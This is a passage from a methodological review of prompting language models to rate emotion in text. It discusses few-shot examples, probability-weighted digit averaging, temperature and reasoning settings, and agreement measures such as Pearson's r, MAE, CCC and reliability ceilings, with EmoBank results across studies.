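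Using the test data to choose the prompt is a less obvious version of the same mistake. Martínez and colleagues used the word list by Warriner and colleagues to decide which instructions worked best, and then reported how well the ratings agreed with that list. This probably did little to inflate the agreement for valence, since GPT-4o agreed slightly better with a separate set of human ratings. The risk is greater for a user who tries twenty prompts on a few hundred sentences and reports the best score.

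The order of the examples can affect the ratings too. A model may be influenced most by the last example, so the worked prompt ends with a neutral one. Order can also bias a model's choice between two texts, so Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, presented the pairs in different orders and averaged the results. To check a few-shot prompt, a user can shuffle the examples, have the model rate a few hundred sentences again and see how much the ratings change.

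### Do examples help?

Liu and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples on English tweets from the *Affect in Tweets* competition. The models rated each tweet's valence and, in other tasks, the intensity of a named emotion such as anger. Each prompt with examples had at least one per category. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human scores, with the intensity results averaged over four emotions.

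| Task | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, examples | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, score from 0 to 1 | .637 | .739 | .811 | .825 |
| Valence, seven classes | .748 | .791 | .788 | .793 |
| Emotion intensity, score from 0 to 1 | .599 | .550 | .656 | .679 |
| Emotion intensity, four classes | .455 | .473 | .620 | .562 |

Examples helped in six of the eight comparisons. For valence they helped every time, and the weaker model gained most. In the intensity tasks, examples lowered ChatGPT's correlation when it gave scores and GPT-4's when it assigned classes. Liu and colleagues suspect that these tasks are more complex and need examples designed for each model. They did not test whether examples help with arousal, and they ran EmoBank only without examples.

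Both models are old, but Licht and colleagues found much the same with newer ones. They had open models from Alibaba and Meta rate American political texts from 1 to 9, with either no examples or five random ones. In one set of texts, the models rated how much fear of immigration people expressed in answers to a survey question. Examples improved the order of the ratings for every model whose results they list in full, and smaller models gained more. The rank correlation, which compares only the order, rose from .63 to .81 for the smallest Qwen model and from .81 to .87 for the largest.

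Examples in the prompt sometimes improved only the ranking of the texts and made the ratings themselves less accurate. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation on the fear texts rose from .68 to .78, but the typical error also grew, from .18 to .27 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same model rated statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding, the correlation rose slightly, from .57 to .61, while the error more than doubled, from .16 to .39.

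Zhang and colleagues also report mixed results for labels, with up to 100 examples per prompt. With examples, ChatGPT's accuracy in telling positive from negative movie reviews rose from 92.3% to 95.3%. On sentences from YouTube videos, it fell from 85.6% to 80.7%, and Claude's accuracy fell too. They conclude that examples significantly improve performance, which is true of most of their comparisons but not of the YouTube ones.

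More examples can help further, at least for valence. Hryhoryeva and colleagues gave their model 10, 15 or 20 earlier texts by the same person with that person's own ratings. The correlation for valence rose from .617 to .647 and then .661, and the average error fell from 0.66 to 0.57 points. For arousal, the correlation stayed between .37 and .38.

### Choosing the examples

The examples in a prompt can be spread evenly over the scale. Licht (2025), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, did this when prompting models to rate arousal in videos, using three or five examples at roughly equal distances between the lowest and highest human ratings. On political texts, however, Licht and colleagues found that examples placed at points along the scale did not consistently work better than five random ones. Random examples may be good enough in data like theirs, but in EmoBank,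 five random sentences would probably all be close to neutral and show the model little about the rest of the scale.

Another approach is to choose different examples for each text, usually the ones most similar to it. But similar texts can express opposite emotions. "Our team lost the final" and "Our team won the final" share a topic and most of their words, but have opposite valence. *Fine-Grained Emotion Recognition via In-Context Learning* (2025) gives such mismatches as one reason earlier methods lose accuracy. Its method uses a smaller model trained on emotion labels to represent each text by its emotional content, then picks the examples with the most similar emotion. *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition* (2025) compares random and retrieved examples for dialogue, and also has a model paraphrase the stored examples so that there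 are more to choose from.

Both studies concern emotion labels. Ratings pose an extra difficulty if each text has its own examples, because two texts may then get different ratings partly due to the examples beside them. With fixed examples, a poor choice affects all texts rated with the same prompt, and a later correction can remove some of the error.

When people rate their own feelings, using examples by the same writer avoids some of these problems. Hryhoryeva and colleagues compared 15 texts by the same person with 15 random texts by other people, chosen so that each label appeared about equally often. They describe the advantage of the same person's texts as small, and the valence correlation was only slightly higher (.647 against .629). The average error fell more clearly, from 0.69 to 0.59 points. The examples apparently taught the model more about how a particular person uses the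 rating scale than about who felt better and when. This method isn't possible with EmoBank, because its ratings are averages over several workers.

Using the model's own ratings as examples did not work well. Hryhoryeva and colleagues replaced the oldest examples with the model's latest predictions, so that the prompt always contained recent texts. The average error for valence rose from 0.59 to 0.64 points. They suspect that mistakes accumulated, because one wrong rating in the prompt can lead to another.

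Hryhoryeva and colleagues also had the model choose an emotion word, which they converted to numbers with a table. This worked because the service workers had picked their own ratings from a grid of such words, where "Active" stands for 2 in valence and 1 in arousal. The results were nearly the same as with separate prompts for numbers, at .647 against .640 for valence and .370 against .368 for arousal. They see this as a sign that words suit language models better than numbers, but the differences are too small to show it.

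### Whole numbers, decimals and the probability of each digit

The worked prompt specifies one decimal place because EmoBank's averages are fractions. On a five-point scale, a model limited to whole numbers would have to give most EmoBank sentences a 3. Ono and colleagues asked for two decimal places.

Even when decimals are allowed, models tend to concentrate their answers on a few numbers, which Licht and colleagues call heaping. One large Llama model gave most of the campaign advertisements in their study either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models tend to give multiples of 5 and 10. One likely cause is that some numbers are far more common than others in the training text. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

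Whole numbers have a technical advantage. A digit from 1 to 9 is normally a single token (one of the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time), but a decimal number consists of several, and in many models so does 10. This is why Licht changed a scale from 0 to 10 into one from 1 to 9. With single digits, the user can read off how probable each possible rating was and calculate an average:

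score = (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 9 × p₉) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉)

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer 1, and so on. The division corrects for any probability that went to tokens other than the nine digits. Martínez and colleagues give an example from their concreteness ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. For "shoot a film", GPT-4o's probabilities were .646 for a 4, .346 for a 3, .006 for a 5 and .001 for a 2. The most probable answer is 4, and the average is 3.66. The average distinguishes this phrase from one with a probability of .99 for a 4, which would also get the answer 4 but would have an average close to 4.0.

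Averaging improves the ratings slightly. Martínez and colleagues found that the correlation with human ratings of concreteness rose from .798 to .812, with a slight improvement in all their other analyses too. Averaging helps least when a model is nearly certain of every answer. Licht and colleagues found that the large Llama model almost always put nearly all the probability on one digit, so its averages were bunched almost as much as its answers. It ranked the advertisements about as well as the largest Qwen model did, but its errors were larger.

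Companies that offer models over the internet may not reveal the probabilities, or may reveal only those of the most likely tokens. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, they could see only the top 20. Typically, at least one digit was missing from that list for more than 90% of the texts. A digit outside the top 20 usually has a tiny probability, so treating that probability as zero, as Licht did in the video study, should change the average very little.

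To use the worked prompt and average the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, a user should ask for a single digit from 1 to 9 and put valence and arousal in separate prompts. In a joint JSON answer, the model writes valence first, so the probabilities for arousal depend on the particular valence it wrote. The results then have to be converted to EmoBank's scale with the formula 1 + (x − 1)/2, which turns ratings of 1, 5 and 9 into 1, 3 and 5.

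Comparing texts in pairs, which works well with human raters, is another way to keep models from overusing certain numbers. Licht and colleagues found that it did not improve models' rankings. With five examples, the largest Qwen model reached a rank correlation of .84 on the fear texts with comparisons and .87 with ratings averaged over probabilities. Comparisons had a smaller typical error (.16 against .20), but they need many more requests because each text has to appear in several pairs.

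### Temperature and repeated answers

A model normally draws each token of its answer at random according to the tokens' probabilities. The temperature setting changes how strongly it favours probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities as they are. At a temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a rating of 4 has a probability of .9 and a rating of 3 has .1. At a temperature of 2, these become .75 and .25, and at 0.5 they become about .99 and .01. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

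Martínez and colleagues and *Psycholinguistic Word Features* used a temperature of 0 so that other researchers could reproduce the ratings. This works only approximately, because models hosted by companies such as OpenAI can give different answers even at 0, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a practical guide. Some models do not let researchers set the temperature, and Ono and colleagues could not set it for GPT-5 mini.

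The alternative is to allow some randomness, ask several times and average the answers, as researchers do with several human raters. The guide recommends this for users who choose a temperature above 0. Inoshita and colleagues collected 40 answers per text from each model, ten at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). At a temperature of 1, repeated sampling approximates the average over digit probabilities but costs more. A user who can see the probabilities can calculate that average exactly from one request. For "shoot a film", where the average is 3.66, a single random answer would typically be off by about half a point, the average of 10 answers by about 0.15 points, and the average of 40 by about 0.08.

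A model's repeated ratings often have little randomness to average out. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of words such as "only" and "even", a model rated the same items 20 times at each of several temperatures between 0 and 2, and its ratings barely changed. The temperature formula explains why. If one digit has a probability of .999 and another .001, a temperature of 2 changes these only to about .97 and .03, so asking 40 times mostly yields the same number. Repetition also doesn't correct a model's consistent errors, such as rating everything too pleasant, and one model's repeated answers can't replace the differing opinions of several people.

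### Reasoning before the rating

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps in mathematics and logic. Ono and colleagues tested whether it also helps with rating emotion. Earlier studies had found much lower correlations for arousal and dominance than for valence, and Ono and colleagues suspected that models were interpreting the sentences too superficially. They ran GPT-5 mini at four levels of reasoning effort, and GPT-4.1 with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table gives the Pearson correlations with EmoBank's reader ratings.

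| Model and setting | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | .760 | .485 | .387 |
| GPT-5 mini, low | .778 | .495 | .471 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | .776 | .494 | .469 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | .773 | .486 | .474 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | .792 | .479 | .447 |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | .792 | .494 | .446 |

At the minimal setting, GPT-5 mini did no reasoning. A little reasoning raised the correlation for dominance by about .08, but the medium and high settings did not raise it further. The correlations for valence and arousal hardly changed at any level, and neither did GPT-4.1's ratings. Ono and colleagues describe the test material as 8,000 sentences, although the standard test set they refer to has 1,000. Even with 1,000 sentences, the gain for dominance is unlikely to be due to chance. Gains of .01 or .02 make no practical difference, whichever number is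 right.

The result gives little support to the idea that superficial reading makes the arousal ratings less accurate. The information needed to rate arousal may be missing, because EmoBank's sentences stand alone and reasoning can't recover context that the model never saw. Disagreement among the workers about arousal also limits how high the correlations can go.

Reasoning can interfere with the average over digit probabilities. Once a model has concluded in writing that a sentence deserves a 4, the probability of the digit 4 is close to 1, and the average loses the uncertainty that made it informative. Licht observed this in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which always reasons at least a little. Its averages for the videos clustered around whole numbers, while those of the other models were spread smoothly. Licht and colleagues left step-by-step prompts out of their comparison for the same reason.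 Ono and colleagues gained little from reasoning for valence and arousal, so switching it off is the better choice there for a user who has access to the probabilities.

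## How agreement with human ratings is measured

Once a model has rated a set of texts, each text has a model rating and a mean human rating. Researchers summarize how well the two agree with one or two figures, most often Pearson's correlation and the mean absolute error. These measure different things, so they can rank two models in opposite orders.

### The formulas

In the formulas below, x is the model's rating of a text, y is the mean human rating of the same text, and n is the number of texts. The sign Σ means adding up over all texts. The averages of the two sets of ratings are m_x and m_y. Their standard deviations, s_x and s_y, measure how widely each set spreads around its average:

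s_x = √( Σ(x − m_x)² / n )

Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(x − m_x)(y − m_y) / (n · s_x · s_y)

For each text, the formula for Pearson's r takes the model's rating minus its average rating and multiplies it by the same difference for the human raters. The product is positive if both rated the text above their average or both rated it below, and negative if one rated it above and the other below. r is the average of these products divided by both standard deviations, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Differences in average or spread between the two sets of ratings don't affect r. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value*, a guide to handling numerical data, illustrates this with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which correlate perfectly although the numbers differ.

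Spearman's rank correlation, written here as r_s, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of ratings. If no two texts share a rating, it simplifies to

r_s = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's rank in the two sets. Suppose a model orders five texts as people do but swaps the lowest two. Then d is 1 for two texts and 0 for the rest, and r_s is 1 − 12/120, or .90. The distances between ratings play no part. If people rate five texts 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 and a model gives 1, 1.2, 3, 4.8 and 5, the order is the same and r_s is 1, while r is .96 because the points no longer lie on a straight line.

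Texts with the same rating share an average rank, which makes the short formula inexact. Such ties are very common when a model answers in whole numbers. Statistical software handles them by calculating r on the shared ranks.

*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) describes a competition for programs that rate how strongly a tweet expresses an emotion. The competition ranked entries by Pearson's correlation (r) but also published Spearman's rank correlation. The paper notes that Spearman's can avoid some distortions in Pearson's but can also ignore relevant information. The two can differ noticeably. For Qwen3-8B's valence ratings of EmoBank sentences, Inoshita and colleagues found an r of .49 and a rank correlation of .59, so the model ordered the sentences better than r alone suggests.

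The mean absolute error is

MAE = Σ|x − y| / n

Mean absolute error (MAE) depends on the scale, since half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to a full point on a scale from 1 to 9. It also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A model that rates every text 0.3 points too pleasant has the same MAE as one that rates half of the texts 0.3 points too pleasant and the other half 0.3 points too unpleasant.

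The concordance correlation coefficient combines correlation with agreement in the numbers themselves. The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed it in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) to check whether two sets of measurements agree:

CCC = 2·r·s_x·s_y / (s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²)

If the averages and standard deviations match, the last term is zero, the rest of the fraction cancels, and CCC equals r. Any mismatch makes the bottom of the fraction larger relative to the top. A CCC of 1 therefore requires every model rating to equal the human one, so that on a graph of model ratings against human ratings, all points lie on the 45-degree line through the origin. An r of 1 requires only that the points lie on some rising straight line.

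Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error*, write CCC as r multiplied by a penalty:

penalty = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is s_x/s_y, the ratio of the two spreads, and u is the difference between the averages divided by √(s_x·s_y). The penalty is at most 1, so CCC is never further from zero than r. If the averages are equal, ratings with twice or half the human spread get the same penalty, .80, because v + 1/v is 2.5 in both cases.

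According to Pandit and Schuller, a series of competitions in recognising emotion from audio and video first ranked entries by the size of their errors and later switched to CCC. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, also describes CCC as common in emotion research and lists two weaknesses. A few extreme ratings can change CCC a lot, and it doesn't separate errors in order from errors in spread. A CCC of .40 can come from a model that orders the texts badly or from one that orders them well but with the wrong spread, so readers also need r.

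### A worked example

Suppose people give five sentences mean valence ratings of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The table compares four made-up models.

| | Ratings of the five sentences | r | MAE | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, twice the human spread | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.60 | .80 |
| Model B, a fifth of the human spread | 2.8, 2.9, 3, 3.1, 3.2 | 1 | 0.48 | .38 |
| Model C, one point too high | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 1 | 1.00 | .50 |
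| Model D, always 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | 0.60 | 0 |

Model A's ratings and the human ratings both average 3. The human ratings lie −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from their average. The squares of these distances add up to 2.5, and dividing by five gives 0.5, so s_y is √0.5, or 0.71. Model A's distances are twice as large, so s_x is √2, or 1.41. The products of the paired distances are 2, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2, which add up to 5, so r is 5/(5 × 1.41 × 0.71), or 1. The errors are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 points, which average 0.60. CCC is 2 × 1 × 1.41 × 0.71 divided by 2 + 0.5 + 0, which is 2/2.5, or .80.

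Model B has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Its CCC is (2 × 1 × 0.14 × 0.71) / (0.02 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.38. Its errors are 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 points, which average 0.48.

Models A and B have the same r, but B has the lower MAE and A has the higher CCC. Model A exaggerates the differences between sentences, and model B gives them all nearly the same rating. A simple formula could convert either model's ratings exactly into the human ones, which is the idea behind calibration. Subtracting 1 would do the same for model C, although it has the largest error in the table.

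Model D gives every sentence the same rating, yet its MAE is the same as model A's. Pandit and Schuller proved that this is a general problem with measures of error. They calculated the highest and lowest CCC possible for a given mean squared error (the average of the squared errors). If the mean squared error equals the variance of the human ratings (their squared standard deviation), CCC can be anything from 0 to .80. Models A and D both have a mean squared error of 0.5, which is also the human variance, but model A's CCC is .80 and model D's is 0.

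Some software divides by n when calculating the standard deviations for CCC, and some divides by n − 1. Dividing by n − 1 would raise model C's CCC from .50 to .56. With hundreds of texts, the difference is negligible.

### GPT-4 against a fine-tuned model

The same conflict between measures appeared when Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2024), in *From Text to Emotion*, compared GPT-4 with BERT, an older and much smaller language model that they fine-tuned on human ratings. GPT-4 rated the valence of 500 EmoBank sentences with a whole number from 1 to 5.

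| | r | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructions only | .764 | 0.645 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | .321 | 0.442 |

GPT-4's ratings correlate with the human ratings far better than BERT's do, but BERT's average error is far lower. Niu and colleagues give two reasons for GPT-4's large error. The human ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 also answered in whole numbers, while the human ratings were averages. If the human average is 3.4, for example, the closest whole number is off by 0.4.

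Niu and colleagues did not publish a CCC, but their figures narrow it down. What follows is a calculation from those figures, not a result of theirs. If GPT-4's average rating equalled the human one, its CCC would be

2 × .764 × 1.16 × 0.54 / (1.16² + 0.54²) ≈ .58

Any difference between GPT-4's average rating and the human average would lower this CCC. That difference can't exceed the MAE of 0.645 points, and even a difference that large would leave a CCC of about .47. It would also require GPT-4 to err in the same direction on every sentence, so the true value is probably closer to .58. BERT's CCC can't be higher than its correlation of .32, so GPT-4 also has the higher CCC, despite its larger average error.

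BERT's small error is also less impressive than it looks. If ratings follow a bell curve, giving every text the average rating produces an MAE of about 0.8 standard deviations. The standard deviation here was 0.54, so that MAE would be 0.43 points, and BERT's was 0.44. The human ratings in this sample may not have followed a bell curve exactly, but BERT evidently did little better than a program that ignores the sentences.

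BERT's training probably helped keep its ratings close to the average. Niu and colleagues trained it to minimise the squared error, which rewards a model for predicting near the average when the text gives it little information. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, describes the same property in programs that grade essays, where this kind of training amounts to estimating the expected score for a given text. GPT-4 worked from instructions alone, without such training on EmoBank's ratings, and its ratings were spread more than twice as widely as people's.

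### How the choice of texts changes the correlation

A correlation depends on the texts as well as on the model. Suppose a model's rating is always the mean human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The correlation is then

r = s_y / √(s_y² + 0.4²)

When a model makes the same errors on two sets of texts, r and CCC are higher for the set whose human ratings vary more. On texts whose human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, r is .60 and CCC is .53. On texts with a standard deviation of 0.6, r is .83 and CCC is .82. The MAE is about 0.32 for both sets, but the errors are larger relative to the differences among texts in the first set.

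A narrow range of texts therefore lowers r, and a sample chosen for strong emotion raises it. Niu and colleagues chose their 500 sentences so that those further from neutral were more likely to be included. This probably made GPT-4's correlation higher than it would have been on a random sample. A standard formula estimates by how much:

r′ = r·k / √(1 − r² + r²·k²)

Here k is the standard deviation of the human ratings in the new sample divided by that in the old one. If the human ratings in a random sample had a standard deviation of 0.40 instead of 0.54, GPT-4's correlation of .764 would fall to about .66. The formula assumes that the same straight line relates the model's ratings to the human ones in both samples, with the same scatter around it, which is only roughly true of real ratings.

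Shapouri found a correlation of about .76 for GPT-4o on the random sample of 300 EmoBank sentences, which matches GPT-4's. But a random sample should contain more neutral sentences, which tend to lower the correlation, so GPT-4o was probably more accurate. Its finer scale, from 1 to 9, may also have helped.

The competition *Affect in Tweets* shows that the same model ratings can correlate more or less strongly with human ones depending on which texts are included. One of its tasks was to sort tweets into valence classes. The organisers calculated each system's correlation once on all test tweets and once without the neutral ones. *Affect in Tweets Using Experts Model* (2019) lists both figures for six systems, the median team and a simple baseline. All eight correlations were higher without the neutral tweets. The winning system, SeerNet, rose from .836 to .884, and the median team from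 .682 to .754.

Correlation falls when only half of the scale is included. In another task, systems scored the valence of tweets from 0 to 1. *SeerNet at SemEval-2018 Task 1* (2018) reports a correlation of only .697 on tweets that people had scored between 0.5 and 1, though this was the best result of any team on those tweets. The system had to tell mildly pleasant tweets from very pleasant ones, and its correlation no longer benefited from separating pleasant tweets from unpleasant ones.

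Correlations are high for single words partly because the words' ratings are widely spread. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, GPT-4o's ratings of words from the ANEW list correlated with human ratings at .90 for valence and .79 for arousal. The list contains strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words, while most EmoBank sentences are close to neutral. The human word ratings are also averaged over more people than EmoBank's, which raises the correlation by making the ratings less noisy.

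Anyone who publishes a correlation should also report the standard deviation of the human ratings, because correlations from samples with very different standard deviations don't show which model is better.

### How unreliable human ratings limit the correlation

Even a perfect model can't correlate perfectly with average human ratings, because those averages contain random error. An average from only five raters is a rough estimate of the average across all possible raters.

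Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between texts. The rest comes from differences between raters and from carelessness. For a single rater, reliability equals the correlation between two raters who judge the same texts, provided their errors are independent. Averaging over more raters leaves the differences between texts as they are and shrinks the chance part. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, R_k, from the reliability of one, R_1:

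R_k = k·R_1 / (1 + (k − 1)·R_1)

Suppose two raters correlate at .25. Each rater's scores contain three units of chance variance for every unit that comes from the texts. Averaging five raters reduces the chance variance to 3/5, or 0.6 units. The reliability of the average is 1/(1 + 0.6), or .625, the same as the formula gives.

The highest correlation a model can reach with the average human rating is the square root of that average's reliability. A perfect model returns the true value T for each text, while the human average is T plus random error. The correlation between them is the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of the human average, and reliability is the square of this ratio. A reliability of .625 limits r to √.625, about .79. The table shows how the limit rises with more raters if two raters correlate at .25.

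| Raters per text | Reliability of the average | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .50 |
| 5 | .63 | .79 |
| 10 | .77 | .88 |
| 20 | .87 | .93 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. One person's ratings had a reliability of .59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of .95. The researchers then paid new workers to rate the whole list twice more, with 13 ratings per pair each time. The two new sets of averages agreed at .94, close to what the formula predicted from two ratings per pair. Wong and Paritosh criticise dataset papers for publishing only the reliability of single ratings when users work with averages, which can make a dataset look much worse than it is.

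It is unclear whether Buechel and Hahn's agreement figures for EmoBank compare each worker with an average that includes that worker's own rating. If they do, the reader ratings limit r to about .89 for valence, .74 for arousal and .69 for dominance. If they don't, the limits are about .95, .90 and .89. These are rough estimates that treat every sentence as having five ratings. The difference hardly matters for valence, but for arousal it determines whether a model with an r of .60 is already close to the limit or still far from it.

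People often use the agreement between two human raters as the target for a model instead. Uto shows why this target is too low. In the example above, two raters correlate at .25. A new rater as reliable as the others would correlate at √(.25 × .625), or about .40, with the average of the five. A model with an r of .50 would predict the average better than the new rater, but would still be well below the limit of .79.

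Uto tested the square-root limit by simulating 1,000 essays, each graded from 0 to 10 by two raters who made random errors. Uto measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure for grades that behaves much like CCC. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, the two raters agreed with each other at only .68, but a model that gave the true grades agreed with the raters' averaged grades at .89, close to the .90 the formula predicted. James cites research that warns against treating agreement among people as a hard ceiling for models. That warning is right about agreement between individual raters, but the square-root limit is a real ceiling as long as the raters' errors are independent and the model has no access to their ratings.

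Chance variation in the human averages also limits how small a model's error can be. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives limits for both correlation and squared error, and notes that a model close to these limits has little room to improve, even if its error is well above zero. If the human averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a reliability of .625, the variation due to chance has a standard deviation of 0.31. Even a perfect model would then miss the human averages by about a quarter of a point on average.

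The limit is an estimate and can be wrong. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) offers an estimate that allows for raters agreeing more about some texts than others. Calculating the limit from the same ratings used to score the model is also risky, because chance in those ratings then affects both. For emotion labels, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each text's raters into two groups, using one for the limit and the other for scoring. Its researchers take a score above the limit as a warning that the limit is too low, that the test ratings have leaked to the model, or that the two calculations don't match, not as evidence that the model is better than people. Leakage is a concern with EmoBank, whose ratings have been public since 2017 and may have been in a model's training text.

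Because reliability is a ratio of variances, it also depends on how widely the texts vary in emotion. The same raters are less reliable on a set of nearly neutral sentences than on a varied one, so the limit that reliability sets on agreement has to be calculated from the sentences used to test the model.

Some researchers divide a model's correlation by the limit to estimate how well it would agree with perfectly reliable averages. An r of .50 with a limit of .79 becomes .63. This corrects for chance but can't show that the raters judged the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, showed this with 1,600 news summaries, which three experts and five online workers had rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance. Both groups' averages were reliable. For coherence, the reliability was .79 for the experts and .83 for the workers. Averaged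 over four qualities, a language model's ratings correlated at .55 with the experts' and .04 with the workers'.

The experts' averages predicted the workers' ratings no better than the model did, so the model did not cause the poor result. As models from the same family got larger, their agreement with the experts rose from .13 to .55, while their agreement with the workers stayed near zero. Narayanan could not identify why the two groups disagreed, because they had different procedures and different backgrounds. Pleasantness is probably easier for untrained people to judge than the quality of a summary, so a gap this wide is less likely in emotion ratings. But EmoBank has only one group of raters per perspective, so a high correlation with it shows agreement only with those online workers under those instructions.

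### Which measure suits which use

For ranking texts, r or the rank correlation is enough, because a wrong average or spread doesn't affect the order. The rank correlation is safer if the model's ratings cluster at the ends of the scale, or if the ratings come from different scales. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which compares model scores given on different rating scales, uses the rank correlation to compare them with human ratings because converting the scores to a common range doesn't change it.

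A user who needs only the most emotional texts should also calculate the correlation for those texts alone. The organisers of the 2017 competition did this for tweets with scores of at least 0.5, because some applications don't need the weakly emotional ones. SeerNet's correlation of .697 on the upper half of the valence scale is a better guide to how well it would pick out the most pleasant tweets than its correlation over the full range.

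A model with a modest r can still be good enough to compare large groups of texts, because random errors largely cancel in an average. In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, the published figures imply that the differences between GPT-4's ratings and the human ones had a standard deviation of at least 0.82 points, which makes a single rating unreliable. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, though, the average of 500 such ratings is typically off by only about 0.04 points.

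Errors that differ between the groups don't cancel out, however many texts there are, and they could account for differences as small as those Shapouri found between headlines. Errors this small hardly change r over all the texts. The average of x − y, with its sign, can show them if it is calculated separately for each group on texts that people have also rated.

The spread of the ratings also affects comparisons between groups. Multiplying r by s_x/s_y gives the average change in the model's ratings for each one-point change in the human ratings. For GPT-4 in the same experiment, this is .764 × 1.16/0.54, or about 1.6. A real difference of 0.2 points between two groups could therefore appear as a third of a point or more. A researcher could correctly report which group is more pleasant but overstate the difference.

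The most demanding case is using the number itself, for example to count the texts that fall below 2 for valence. CCC and MAE both matter for this use. MAE should be compared with the error of a program that always gives the average rating and with the error that even a perfect model would have.

Fixed thresholds for a good CCC don't work well for emotion ratings. The statistics program MedCalc lists a scale, proposed by McBride in 2005, on which any value below .90 is poor. That cutoff may be reasonable for two instruments that measure the same physical quantity. But if five raters correlate with one another at .25, even a perfect model's CCC with their average rating could not exceed .79, so it would count as poor.

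## How closely model ratings match human ratings

On EmoBank, valence ratings from recent prompted models correlate with the human averages at roughly .65 to .80, and arousal and dominance ratings at roughly .3 to .5. Models trained on EmoBank's ratings do somewhat better. Scores from different studies are not directly comparable, because the studies used different sentences and prompts, and sometimes different versions of the human ratings.

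### The EmoBank scores

The table lists Pearson correlations. The last three rows are models trained on EmoBank's human ratings. They come from Ono and colleagues; Mukherjee, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Affect Dimensions in Detecting Emotions from Tweets*; and Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensional Emotion Detection from Categorical Emotion*. A dash means the study gives no figure.

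| Model | Study | Prompt or training | Sentences | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | zero-shot, writer | 1,000, test set | .554 | .320 | −.121 |
| GPT-4 | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | zero-shot, writer | 1,000, test set | .723 | .364 | .193 |
| GPT-4 | Niu and colleagues, 2024 | zero-shot, whole numbers | 500, weighted towards strong emotion | .764 | – | – |
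| GPT-4o | Shapouri, 2025 | few-shot | 300, random | .76 | .51 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Ono and colleagues, 2026 | zero-shot, reader | test set, size unclear | .792 | .479 | .447 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | Ono and colleagues, 2026 | zero-shot, reader | test set, size unclear | .778 | .495 | .471 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Inoshita and colleagues, 2026 | zero-shot, reader | 2,000, selected | .669 | .342 | .336 |
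| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inoshita and colleagues, 2026 | zero-shot, reader | 2,000, selected | .658 | .342 | .280 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inoshita and colleagues, 2026 | zero-shot, reader | 2,000, selected | .562 | .227 | .206 |
| Qwen3-8B | Inoshita and colleagues, 2026 | zero-shot, reader | 2,000, selected | .486 | .188 | .193 |
| BERTweet | Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021 | trained on EmoBank | 1,000, test set | .821 | .553 | .493 |
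| RoBERTa-Large | Park and colleagues, 2019 | trained on EmoBank | 1,000, test set | .829 | .569 | .513 |
| Six RoBERTa-Large models combined | Ono and colleagues, 2026 | trained on EmoBank | 1,000, test set | .833 | .554 | .522 |

The 2024 rows for ChatGPT and GPT-4 used the same prompt and sentences, so the gain between them came from the model. ChatGPT's dominance ratings had a slight negative correlation with the human ones. The prompt's end points, which fit only valence, may have contributed, though GPT-4's correlation was weakly positive with the same wording. Open models of the time did much worse. Liu and colleagues report valence correlations of .184 for Vicuna and .237 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, later reached .562 in another study.

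GPT-4.1's dominance correlation is more than twice GPT-4's, but Ono and colleagues also used a different prompt and asked about the reader instead of the writer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model.

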